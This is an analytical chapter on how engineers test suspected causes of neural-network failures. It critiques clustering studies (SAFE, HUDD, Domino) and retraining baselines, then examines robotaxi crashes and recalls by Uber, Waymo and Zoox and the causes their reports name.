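An engineer who suspects that sunglasses cause a cluster of gaze failures can ask other people what the images have in common, or retrain the network on similar images and see whether the failures disappear. Researchers have tried both, but mostly in ways that don't confirm the suspected cause.

### Picking the shared feature from a list

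When Fahmy and colleagues estimated how much inspection work HUDD saves, they assumed that five images per cluster would be enough. Attaoui and colleagues tested this assumption for SAFE with 19 PhD students from the universities of Luxembourg and Ottawa. Most knew the fundamentals of machine learning, and a few worked on safety.

Each student answered three questions online, with 5, 10 and 15 images. The images for each question came from one randomly chosen SAFE cluster, and each question used a different network. The student used a checklist to mark what the images had in common, or chose "None of the above". The researchers had written 21 descriptions for the checklist, one for each simulator value at which they expected failures, such as "The eyes are abnormally open". They counted an answer as correct if it matched the likely cause they had assigned to the cluster.

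| Network | Correct with 5 images | With 10 images | With 15 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 80% | 88% | 67% |
| Eye closure | 83% | 83% | 86% |
| Head pose | 100% | 83% | 67% |
| All three | 89% | 84% | 74% |

Overall, 17 of the 19 students were right with five images, and 14 were right with fifteen. Chance could easily explain that difference (p = 0.4). Attaoui and colleagues conclude that five images are enough, but 19 answers are too few to establish this firmly. The 95% confidence interval for the five-image score runs from about 67% to 99%.

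The researchers suggest that students did worse with 15 images because larger samples are tiring and more often include images that don't fit the rest. If so, it is worth looking at more images, because the ones that don't fit may have a different cause. An engineer who looks at only five might never learn that the cluster is mixed. The students' scores would not measure this, since they depend only on naming the main feature.

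A student guessing at random among 21 descriptions would be right about 5% of the time, so people can clearly see what many of SAFE's clusters have in common. The variance-reduction test had found such similarities only in the simulator's settings. But Attaoui and colleagues go too far when they call 89% a lower bound for experienced engineers, because engineers at work have no checklist and must think of a shared feature, such as sunglasses, themselves.

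The study also doesn't test whether the shared feature causes the failures. The students saw only images the network got wrong, and the researchers had decided in advance which features were likely causes. A student who correctly recognised eyes near the border between two gaze classes confirmed what the images show, but not that the network fails more often near that border.

### Writing a description and testing it

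In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) set a harder task. Participants had to write their own descriptions, and the researchers checked whether the network did worse on images that matched them. The network was a ResNet-18 that identifies the kinds of object in COCO's everyday photographs, and a failure was an object that it missed.

The 15 participants were computer science students with some experience of machine learning. They looked at groups of photographs from three sources. Domino uses CLIP's features, and PlaneSpot clusters the network's own features together with its confidence. The third source, the baseline, was a random sample of the network's failures, meant to imitate an engineer looking through them unsorted.

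Each source supplied four groups for each of five objects (aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), which made 60 groups. Three participants described each group, giving 180 descriptions. For each group, a participant saw up to 20 photographs with the failures marked, but did not know which source had supplied the group.

To check a description such as "broccoli on pizza", the researchers had CLIP rank the photographs of broccoli by how well they matched it. They confirmed up to 40 matches by eye and computed the network's accuracy on them. They counted the description as correct if the network's accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower on these matches than on 100 typical photographs of broccoli. They left out 44 descriptions for which they found fewer than 15 matches.

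Of the remaining 136 descriptions, 70 (51%) were correct. The share was 35% for random failures, 49% for PlaneSpot and 73% for Domino. Only Domino's lead over random failures was statistically significant. Some of the "incorrect" descriptions may still name a condition that raises the failure rate, but by less than 20 percentage points.

The percentages also depend heavily on how the researchers chose the photographs for the check. CLIP tends to rank clear, unobstructed views first, and these are easier for the network. It found the broccoli in 88% of the typical photographs but in only 58% of all photographs of broccoli. Johnson and colleagues therefore repeated the check in two other ways:

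| Photographs that match the description | Compared with | Random failures | PlaneSpot | Domino |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest to the description | Typical photographs of the object | 35% | 49% | 73% |
| Closest to the description | All photographs of the object | 20% | 41% | 53% |
| Closer to the description than to the object's name | All photographs of the object | 48% | 67% | 89% |

Domino ranks first each time, so its advantage over random failures is fairly reliable. The share of its descriptions that are correct is much less certain, ranging from 53% to 89%. The photographs for the check came from the same test images as the groups, so some of the failures that suggested a description may also have helped confirm it.

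### Agreement and correctness

The participants also marked which of the 20 photographs matched their description. About 13 matched on average for Domino and PlaneSpot, compared with 9 for random failures. Descriptions that matched nearly the whole group were no more reliable than the others. Among Domino and PlaneSpot descriptions that matched at least 15 photographs, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions for these two methods.

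Johnson and colleagues attribute this to how the algorithms select images. Suppose a network misses the giraffe in 10% of all giraffe photographs, and also in 10% of the 400 that show a giraffe beside a tree. An algorithm that looks for similar images with many failures might return 20 of these 400, including 15 of the 40 failures. The network fails on 75% of this group, and everyone who sees the group will notice the trees, but trees make no difference to the failure rate. HUDD and SAFE are the extreme case, because their clusters contain only failures.

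Participants often described the same group differently. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot groups, and all three gave different ones for 30%. Judging whether two descriptions were equivalent was also difficult. Two annotators disagreed about 22 of the 48 pairs that at least one of them marked as equivalent.

Agreement between readers mostly measures how noticeable a feature is. Three engineers who look at images of drivers with turned heads and sunglasses may all write "turned head" because they notice it first, even if the sunglasses cause the failures. If one writes "sunglasses" and another writes "bright sunlight", their disagreement gives the team two conditions to test.

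Johnson and colleagues recommend that tools also help people look for evidence against their descriptions. For the sunglasses cluster, that would mean finding drivers in sunglasses whose gaze the network classified correctly. Several participants similarly asked to see the network's results on more images.

The 89% for SAFE and the 51% here measure different things. The students in SAFE's study recognised a feature that the researchers already knew the images shared, while Johnson and colleagues tested whether a named condition had a higher failure rate. Attaoui and colleagues could have added such a test by rendering new images with and without each feature the students ticked.

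### How HUDD and SAFE choose images for retraining

Retraining starts with a large set of new images that nobody has labelled. HUDD selects some of them for labelling by comparing their heatmaps with those of the failing test images. It takes this many images for cluster i:

Uᵢ = (number of test images × 0.3) × (1 − test accuracy) × (failures in cluster i / all failures).

The number of test images times (1 − test accuracy) is the number of failures, so the formula reduces to 30% of the failures in the cluster. A cluster of 500 failures gets 150 new images. HUDD assigns each new image to the cluster that contains the most similar failing image, starting with the closest matches. Once a cluster is full, further images go to their next-closest cluster with room.

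HUDD then balances the clusters by copying randomly chosen images until every cluster is as large as the largest one. Fahmy and colleagues do this so that retraining also addresses rare causes. For the gaze network, which had 16 clusters, balancing increased the 1,615 selected images to 4,192, or 262 per cluster. But a cluster with ten failures gets only three new images, and HUDD would have to repeat each of them about 87 times. The network might memorise those three images without learning much about the condition they share.

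Finally, HUDD continues training the existing network on the original training set plus the balanced images. It keeps the original images so that the network doesn't get worse at what it already does well.

SAFE compares images by their VGG-16 features and assigns each new image to the cluster with the nearest core point. It also selects about 30% as many images as there were failures, but divides them among clusters in proportion to how many new images each cluster received. If a cluster contains 5% of the failures but receives 40% of the new images, HUDD would take 5% of its selection from that cluster, and SAFE would take 40%.

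SAFE's rule has an advantage when none of the new images show a cluster's condition, such as sunglasses. SAFE may then assign no images to that cluster, while HUDD would fill it with other images that engineers would have to label. Attaoui and colleagues write that SAFE retrains the network in the same way as HUDD, but their list of steps doesn't include balancing.

### Most of the gain came without the clusters

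Fahmy and colleagues compared HUDD with two baselines that label the same number of new images, chosen at random. The "random failures" baseline keeps only the images the network gets wrong, while the "random images" baseline keeps them all. In both cases, the researchers copied images until the set was as large as HUDD's balanced set. They retrained each network ten times per method.

| Network | Accuracy before | Random failures | Random images | HUDD | SAFE |
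|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 95.95% | 95.77% | 95.80% | 96.23% | 96.74% |
| Eye closure | 88.03% | 91.65% | 92.33% | 94.41% | 96.29% |
| Head pose | 44.07% | 66.73% | 66.30% | 68.13% | 69.58% |
| Face landmarks | 44.99% | 72.02% | 73.83% | 75.23% | 79.17% |
| Traffic signs | 81.65% | 92.63% | 92.73% | 93.03% | 93.47% |
| Eyeglasses | 84.12% | 96.63% | 96.67% | 97.04% | 97.14% |

The baseline figures come from the HUDD paper. The SAFE paper gives different values for random failures in two rows, and one of those values conflicts with the paper's text.

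HUDD outperformed the better baseline on every network, by between 0.30 and 2.08 percentage points. For head pose, HUDD's gain was 24.06 points, only 1.40 more than that of random selection, which therefore achieved 94% of HUDD's gain. On the other networks, excluding gaze, the better baseline achieved between 67% and 97% of HUDD's gain. SAFE outperformed HUDD, and the difference was statistically significant on every network except eyeglasses. SAFE's lead over the better baseline ranged from 0.47 points for eyeglasses to 5.34 for face landmarks.

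The gaze network is the exception, because both baselines made it slightly worse. HUDD reduced the network's 5,371 failures by about 370, and SAFE reduced them by about 1,050. Random selection probably helps less when a network is already right 96% of the time, because the network can handle most of the new images.

These results support using HUDD or SAFE to choose images when labelling is expensive. They are much weaker evidence that the clusters identify causes. Head-pose accuracy rose from 44% to 68% with the 17 clusters, but it would have risen to nearly 67% without any clusters, so the increase alone does not prove that the clusters were right about the causes.

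Even HUDD's small lead may come from choosing images that resemble known failures, which the baselines don't do, rather than from the clusters. A fairer baseline would pick the new images closest to any failing image, regardless of cluster. SAFE did better than HUDD even though it ignores how common each kind of failure is when dividing images among clusters, which suggests that this division may not matter much.

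The baselines also don't show how much the networks gained from the new images, because all the retrained networks received further training on the original images too. According to the paper, the random-failures baseline for head pose found only about 13 failures per run among 481 images, and the researchers copied these to make 697. Accuracy still rose by 22.66 points. If the count is right, either the network learned a lot from 13 images or much of the gain came from the extra training. But the count may be wrong, because at the test set's failure rate the network should have failed on about 270 of the 481 images. Retraining a network for equally long on the original images alone would have shown how much of the gain came from the extra training.

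The researchers also measured accuracy on the same test set that the clusters came from. HUDD and SAFE selected new images that resembled failures in that set, while the baselines did not use those failures. Part of HUDD and SAFE's lead may therefore be specific to those test images. This matters most for head pose, where every test image shows the same face. Checking this would require a second test set that was not used to select images.

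### Retraining on one cluster at a time

*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) uses retraining to test individual clusters of failures. The study retrained a network on 85% of one cluster, then tested it on the remaining 15% and on all the other clusters. If the cluster has its own cause, the network should improve more on that 15% than on the other clusters.

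In one published case, a network retrained on part of one cluster was right on 77% of that cluster's remaining images and 30% of the images in other clusters. *GIST* (2023) reports the same kind of test on image and text networks. For one set of five clusters from an image classifier, accuracy was 74% to 100% on the cluster used for retraining and at most about 10% on the others. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) repeated the test on three randomly chosen clusters per dataset, with a similar result. Its researchers conclude that each cluster represents a unique fault.

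That conclusion is too strong. All these images were failures, so accuracy on every cluster was 0% before retraining. A rise to 30% on the other clusters means retraining on one cluster also corrected many failures in them. The 2021 study says some of this was expected, because repairing one fault may partly repair related ones.

The test can also count one cause several times. Suppose a network fails on eyes near a gaze border, and the clustering separates the blue eyes from the brown eyes. Retraining on the blue eyes may help other blue eyes most, because they are most like the new training images. The test would then count two faults, although both clusters have the same cause. This is a realistic concern, since the best of the 99 clustering pipelines produced about six clusters for each injected cause.

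With injected failures, researchers could easily measure how often this happens. They could retrain a network on part of one cluster of blurred images, then test it on the rest of that cluster, the other blurred clusters and the dark ones. If the other blurred clusters improved as much as the rest of the first cluster, the blurred clusters would clearly share a fault.

Chen and colleagues ran a similar comparison for HiBug2, whose slices are combinations of tags. After they repaired one slice, the network also improved on slices that shared a tag with it. They conclude that error slices are not distinct bugs.

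### Testing one named condition

To confirm a cause such as a shortage of sunglasses in the training data, an engineer needs to test that condition directly, on images that were not used to form the cluster. The engineer could photograph drivers with and without sunglasses, in the same poses and light. Some of the drivers would supply training images and the rest test images.

The engineer would then make three retrained versions of the network, all trained for equally long. One version would get extra images with sunglasses, another would get the same number of images of the same drivers without them, and the third would get no new images. These invented failure rates show what the result might look like:

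| Network | Failures with sunglasses | Failures without sunglasses |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 50% | 4% |
| Retrained without new images | 46% | 4% |
| Retrained on drivers without sunglasses | 40% | 3% |
| Retrained on drivers with sunglasses | 12% | 3% |

Because the pictures in each pair differ only in the sunglasses, the first row would show that sunglasses trigger the failures. Retraining lowers the failure rate with sunglasses by 38 points, but 10 of these come from extra training and new drivers. The other 28 come from the sunglasses in the new images, which is good evidence that the training data contained too few images with sunglasses.

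If both versions with new images had reached 12%, the training data would have needed more drivers rather than more sunglasses. If neither had improved, sunglasses would still be the trigger, but adding images would be the wrong repair, perhaps because dark lenses hide the eye from the camera. Retraining results vary randomly, so the engineer should retrain each version several times. The test should also include other conditions, such as turned heads, in case the repair causes new failures.

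None of the retraining experiments described above does all of this. Fahmy et al. and Attaoui et al. retrained on images for all clusters at once and reported only overall accuracy. The tests on single clusters used the remaining images from those clusters and did not separate a named condition from the other features those images shared.

With a simulator, the full test would be fairly quick. Rendering 1,000 images with IEE-Faces at 20 seconds each would take less than six hours. Fahmy and colleagues could use this test to find out whether the unfamiliar face caused the head-pose failures, as long as they tested the retrained networks on a face that none of the networks had seen.

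## Robotaxi recalls and the causes they name

When a driverless taxi goes wrong, people see what the car did, but engineers have to work out afterwards whether a network misread an image. Several steps lie between the image and the car's behavior. In the car's automated driving system (ADS), detection finds objects in each camera image or laser scan. Tracking links the detections over time, which gives each object a speed and direction. Prediction estimates where each object will go next, and planning picks a path and speed for the car. Operating rules limit the roads and weather in which the car may drive, and remote staff answer queries from the car.

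A car can therefore fail on the road even when every network output is right. Two 2025 recalls by Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, concern the middle steps. One covers software that could wrongly predict the movement of a vehicle approaching slowly from the side and stopping (notice reproduced by CarComplaintData, 2025). In the other, a Zoox car that had stopped or was barely moving could lose track of a person lying right beside it and drive off (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037*, 2025). Adding training images of vehicles and people would not be the obvious fix for either problem.

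The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety in the United States and oversees recalls. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate agency, investigates crashes and issues recommendations. The two agencies produce very different evidence about causes.

### The Tempe crash, second by second

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system, and a safety driver sat behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published a full accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), and a 16-page document on the driving system alone, *Vehicle Automation Report*.

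The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but it never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, according to NTSB findings quoted in Bus & Motorcoach News. *Blind Spot*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says the classification affected the braking because the system reset its tracking each time it reclassified her, so it did not register that she was moving into the car's path.

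The delay mattered because the braking a car needs rises quickly as time runs out. A car travelling at speed v that is t seconds from an obstacle has a distance of v × t in which to stop, which requires a deceleration of

v² / (2vt) = v / (2t).

The table applies this to a steady 40 mph (17.9 m/s), the car's speed 1.2 seconds before impact. Hard braking on a dry road slows a car at roughly 8 m/s².

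| Time before impact | Event | Braking needed to stop in time |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | First detection | 1.6 m/s² |
| 1.5 s | System plans to swerve around an object it treats as unmoving | 6.0 m/s² |
| 1.2 s | Car still travelling at 40 mph | 7.5 m/s² |
| 0.2 s | System alerts the driver to a controlled slowdown | 45 m/s² |

Just after the 1.5-second mark, the system identified her as a moving bicycle on a collision course and dropped the plan to swerve. Hard braking might still have stopped the car, but Uber's developers had disabled the system's emergency braking and steering because these functions behaved erratically, so the car began to slow gradually. Fortune (2019) reports that the safety driver was watching a video on her phone, and that less than five months earlier Uber had cut the number of safety drivers in each test car to one.

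Grouping the failing images would have revealed only the first failure, the misclassification. An engineer might have found a cluster of people with bicycles at night and added more such images to the training set. That could have helped Herzberg, but the tracker would still have discarded the history of the next object whose class kept changing. A tracker that kept the history could have worked despite the wrong classes.

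So the crash has no single root cause, in the sense of one defect whose removal prevents the failure. Stable classification, a better tracker, working emergency brakes or an attentive driver might each have prevented it. The logs make it possible to examine each of these separately. Uber partly did this when it told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. With four seconds left, a deceleration of 2.2 m/s² is enough to avoid the crash. Uber therefore tested the remedy on the original case, although it was testing its own software. It had also made extensive changes by then, so the result doesn't show which one was decisive.

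### What a recall report contains

US regulations require a manufacturer that decides its vehicles have a safety defect to file a Part 573 report, which NHTSA publishes. The form includes a field for the cause. The robotaxi companies Waymo and Zoox left that field blank in all four of the recalls below. In the report for an earlier Waymo recall over collisions with chains and gates, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), the field contains only "NR". Anything the companies disclose about causes is in the description of the defect, the chronology or the remedy.

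The company may have a diagnosis even when the field is blank. Waymo's reports describe a Field Safety Committee that reviews incidents and can restrict driving or order urgent software changes, and a Safety Board that decides on recalls. Waymo keeps their analyses internal. NHTSA can demand more information, but in the public copy of a Waymo reply from another investigation, the answers about individual incidents are blank.

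The number of vehicles in a recall is also a poor guide to how often the failure happens. Every car that runs the same software version has the same defect, so the companies report that 100% of the recalled cars have it, even if only one has ever failed. In a recall for a faulty batch of brake hoses, by contrast, only some of the cars have the defect.

### Water that the car detected

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers Waymo's flood recall of 3,791 vehicles and describes one incident. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. Waymo describes the defect in the same terms, saying that on higher-speed roads the car may slow but not stop.

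The car had detected the water, so adding more training images of flooded roads would be the wrong first response. Waymo's wording is consistent with two possible explanations for what went wrong afterwards. The system may have underestimated the depth, which would still be a perception problem, or the planner may have had no rule for stopping, perhaps because stopping in a fast lane is itself dangerous.

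There was only one incident, so there was nothing to group. Waymo drew the condition "higher-speed roadways" from that incident, which happened on such a road, and possibly from internal tests. The report has no figures on how the cars handle water on slower roads.

The first remedy could not test the diagnosis either. On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from places where they might meet a flooded high-speed road. In the sum for the field failure rate, this lowers the exposure to the scenario but doesn't change the failure rate within it. This was a sensible quick measure, but it would work equally well if the cause were depth estimation, planning or something nobody had thought of. NHTSA (2026) acknowledged the recall but told Waymo to describe the actual remedy in an amended report. Waymo was still developing that remedy in May 2026.

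### Construction zones and "and/or"

Waymo's construction-zone recall includes enough incidents to group. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles capable of driverless freeway travel. In Phoenix, six cars did not recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction.

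According to Waymo, the cars gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone. The first cause is a planning failure and the second a perception failure. Given the "and/or", each of the seven Bay Area incidents could have had either cause or both. The chronology is more definite about Phoenix, where it describes signs that the cars did not recognise.

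The thirteen incidents are also weaker evidence than thirteen independent failures would be. One of the Phoenix incidents happened on 11 April and the other five on 19 April, and all seven Bay Area incidents happened on 18 May. Cars that run the same software and meet the same cones tend to make the same mistake, so these may amount to three or four independent situations. The clustering studies have the same problem when one cause produces many near-identical failing images.

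After the April incidents, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had measures in place to improve how its cars recognised and responded to closures. The Bay Area incidents followed a month later. Either the measures did not work well enough, or they addressed ramp signs and known closures but had little effect on how the cars handled cones between lanes. Waymo then restricted freeway driving again until it could identify and address the root causes.

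Freeway driving began to resume on 25 June, so Waymo presumably had a diagnosis by then. Yet its report of 2 July still joins the causes with "and/or", as in NHTSA's copy of the 17 June version. The remedy addresses the causes on both sides of the "and/or". New software recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and made more remote assistance possible. If the incidents stop, nobody outside Waymo will know which of these changes mattered. The report could not have shown whether the incidents had stopped, because the last cars received the software only three days before Waymo filed it.

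To separate the two causes, Waymo could rerun the Bay Area incidents in simulation with one change switched on at a time. Here are some invented results for the seven cars, A to G:

| Software in the simulation | Cars that still enter the closed lanes |
|---|---|
| Old version | A, B, C, D, E, F, G |
| Better recognition only | E, F, G |
| New priorities only | A, B, C, D, G |
| Both changes | None |

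Failure to recognise the zone would be the cause of incidents A to D, meaning that repairing it alone would prevent the failure. In E and F, the cause would be the priorities. G needs both repairs, so a report that assigned every incident to one cause would get G wrong. The repairs have to be tested online with newly generated images, because a car that brakes earlier than the real one did sees the cones from a different place.

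A cruder test gives the planner a perfect description of the scene. If the car still enters the zone, the planner is at fault. If it stays out, the failure required a perception error, but the planner may still be partly to blame, because every detector makes mistakes and a planner has to tolerate some of them. In the Tempe crash, the car would probably have braked in time with a perfect classifier, but the system was also badly designed, because it discarded a pedestrian's history when her label changed. How much of the blame goes to perception depends on how many errors the engineers had agreed the later steps must handle, and recall reports don't disclose that.

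### One fire scene

Zoox's smoke recall comes closest to the failures that HUDD and SAFE cluster, because its stated cause is a failure to detect. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) covers 105 vehicles whose software "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke". On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox car encountered smoke that hid an active fire scene with no cones around it. The car drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed with guidance from a remote employee.

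The hard braking shows that the car eventually reacted to something. It may have missed the smoke and reacted to a fire engine behind it, detected the smoke too late, or detected it early and treated it as harmless. The phrase "detect and respond" covers all three possibilities. According to Zoox, the software already had some ability to detect and respond to smoke, and the update improves it.

Zoox carried out its own investigation of the cause over about two weeks, searched its records for similar events and found none. It released new software on 15 July. The report does not describe testing that software on the 20 June recording or on simulated smoke of varying thickness.

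Waiting to see whether the failure recurs is a very slow way to test the update. Zoox replaced the recalled software after about twelve weeks on public roads. If such an event happens once every twelve weeks on average, the chance of seeing none in the next twelve weeks would be e⁻¹, or 37%, even if the update did nothing. That chance would fall to 5% only after about 36 weeks without an event. Zoox had never seen this kind of event before, so the true rate may well be lower and the wait longer.

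NHTSA had meanwhile grouped together a much larger set of incidents. In July 2026 its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to developers about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders (Quartz, 2026). Cars had entered emergency scenes, cut off ambulances and failed to react to flares, smoke or cones. He called such failures a "functional insufficiency", which is also ISO 21448's term for the weakness that a triggering condition exposes. Grouping the incidents by their effect makes sense for a regulator, because the harm to a fire crew is the same whatever the cause. But the incidents cannot all come from one defect, since the companies run different software.

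### School buses before and after the repair

Waymo's school-bus recall has the most precise diagnosis of the four. It covers 3,067 vehicles that could stop or begin stopping for a school bus with flashing red lights, then drive on too early. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's software has long included features that keep its cars from holding up buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the system sometimes computed that the waiting car was in the bus's way and moved the car on.

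The car had stopped for the bus, but the combination of a new prediction method and an old priority rule made it start again. This could have happened without any image classifier failing, so someone looking for the cause in images of buses could have searched for a long time without finding it.

The evidence is also stronger than a cluster of failures could provide, because it includes a comparison over time. Waymo's engineers were investigating a rise in the rate at which cars passed stopped buses. The priority rule predated this problem, which appeared only with the new release. Waymo identified 12 related traffic citations, all between 25 September and 14 November 2025. The analysis behind this account is not public, but the account is specific enough that others could find errors in it.

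By 17 November, Waymo had updated every affected car with software that no longer prioritized clearing the way over waiting for the bus. If the diagnosis was right and complete, the violations should have stopped.

Waymo's cars kept illegally passing school buses in Austin, Texas, after the company updated them. The school district, which has cameras on all of its buses, counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week, in a letter dated 20 November (Austin ISD, 2025). Five of them came after Waymo had assured the district on 5 November that updates were in place. The update was still reaching cars until 17 November, so those five are weak evidence that it failed. Later violations are stronger evidence. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026) lists violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January.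 In early December the district had lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test, and its transport director told School Transportation News that two or three violations followed.

Waymo said in January that it had seen "material improvement". The Austin figures are too small to show whether it had. The number of violations rose from 19 to 24 in the eight weeks or so to mid-January. If schools were open for five of those weeks, the rate was one violation a week, down from 1.5 before, and a drop of that size could easily be due to chance.

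On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy works. NHTSA wrote that most of the incidents it had identified in its earlier investigation happened after the remedy date. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. NHTSA still listed the query as open at the start of December.

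A majority of incidents after the repair does not prove that the repair failed, because the weekly rate could still have fallen. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the nine weeks before the remedy date and 30 in the next 35 school weeks. Then 60% of the incidents came after the repair, although the weekly rate fell from 2.2 to 0.9. The real numbers are not available because NHTSA marked the totals in its filing as confidential (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026).

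Waymo told Reuters that it had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but part of that period was summer holiday, and not every incident leads to a citation. For example, Waymo was not cited for the first event it traced to the August software, on 22 September 2025.

The incidents after the repair may also have other causes. NHTSA groups incidents by what the car did. Its investigation began with a car in Atlanta that failed to stop and remain stopped for a bus, and in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) it asks Waymo about similar incidents. Waymo's recall identifies one mechanism behind such incidents. The Austin transport director described some cars that passed a bus without stopping, which a rule that restarts a waiting car cannot explain.

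The preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) partly explain one later incident. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and asked remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?" An employee in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. To a bystander, this would have looked just like the defect in the recall, since the car stopped, waited and left too early. But a person gave the wrong answer, and the November software change was never meant to prevent that. Perception may have contributed too, because a system that had confidently identified the signals would not have needed to ask.

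NHTSA intends to identify the causes of the later incidents and to assess the remedy, and its assessment will depend on those causes. If cars are still restarting because of the old priority rule, the software change failed. If most of the incidents involve wrong answers from remote staff, or cars that never recognised the bus's signals, the change may have worked as Waymo designed it, but the recall was too narrow.
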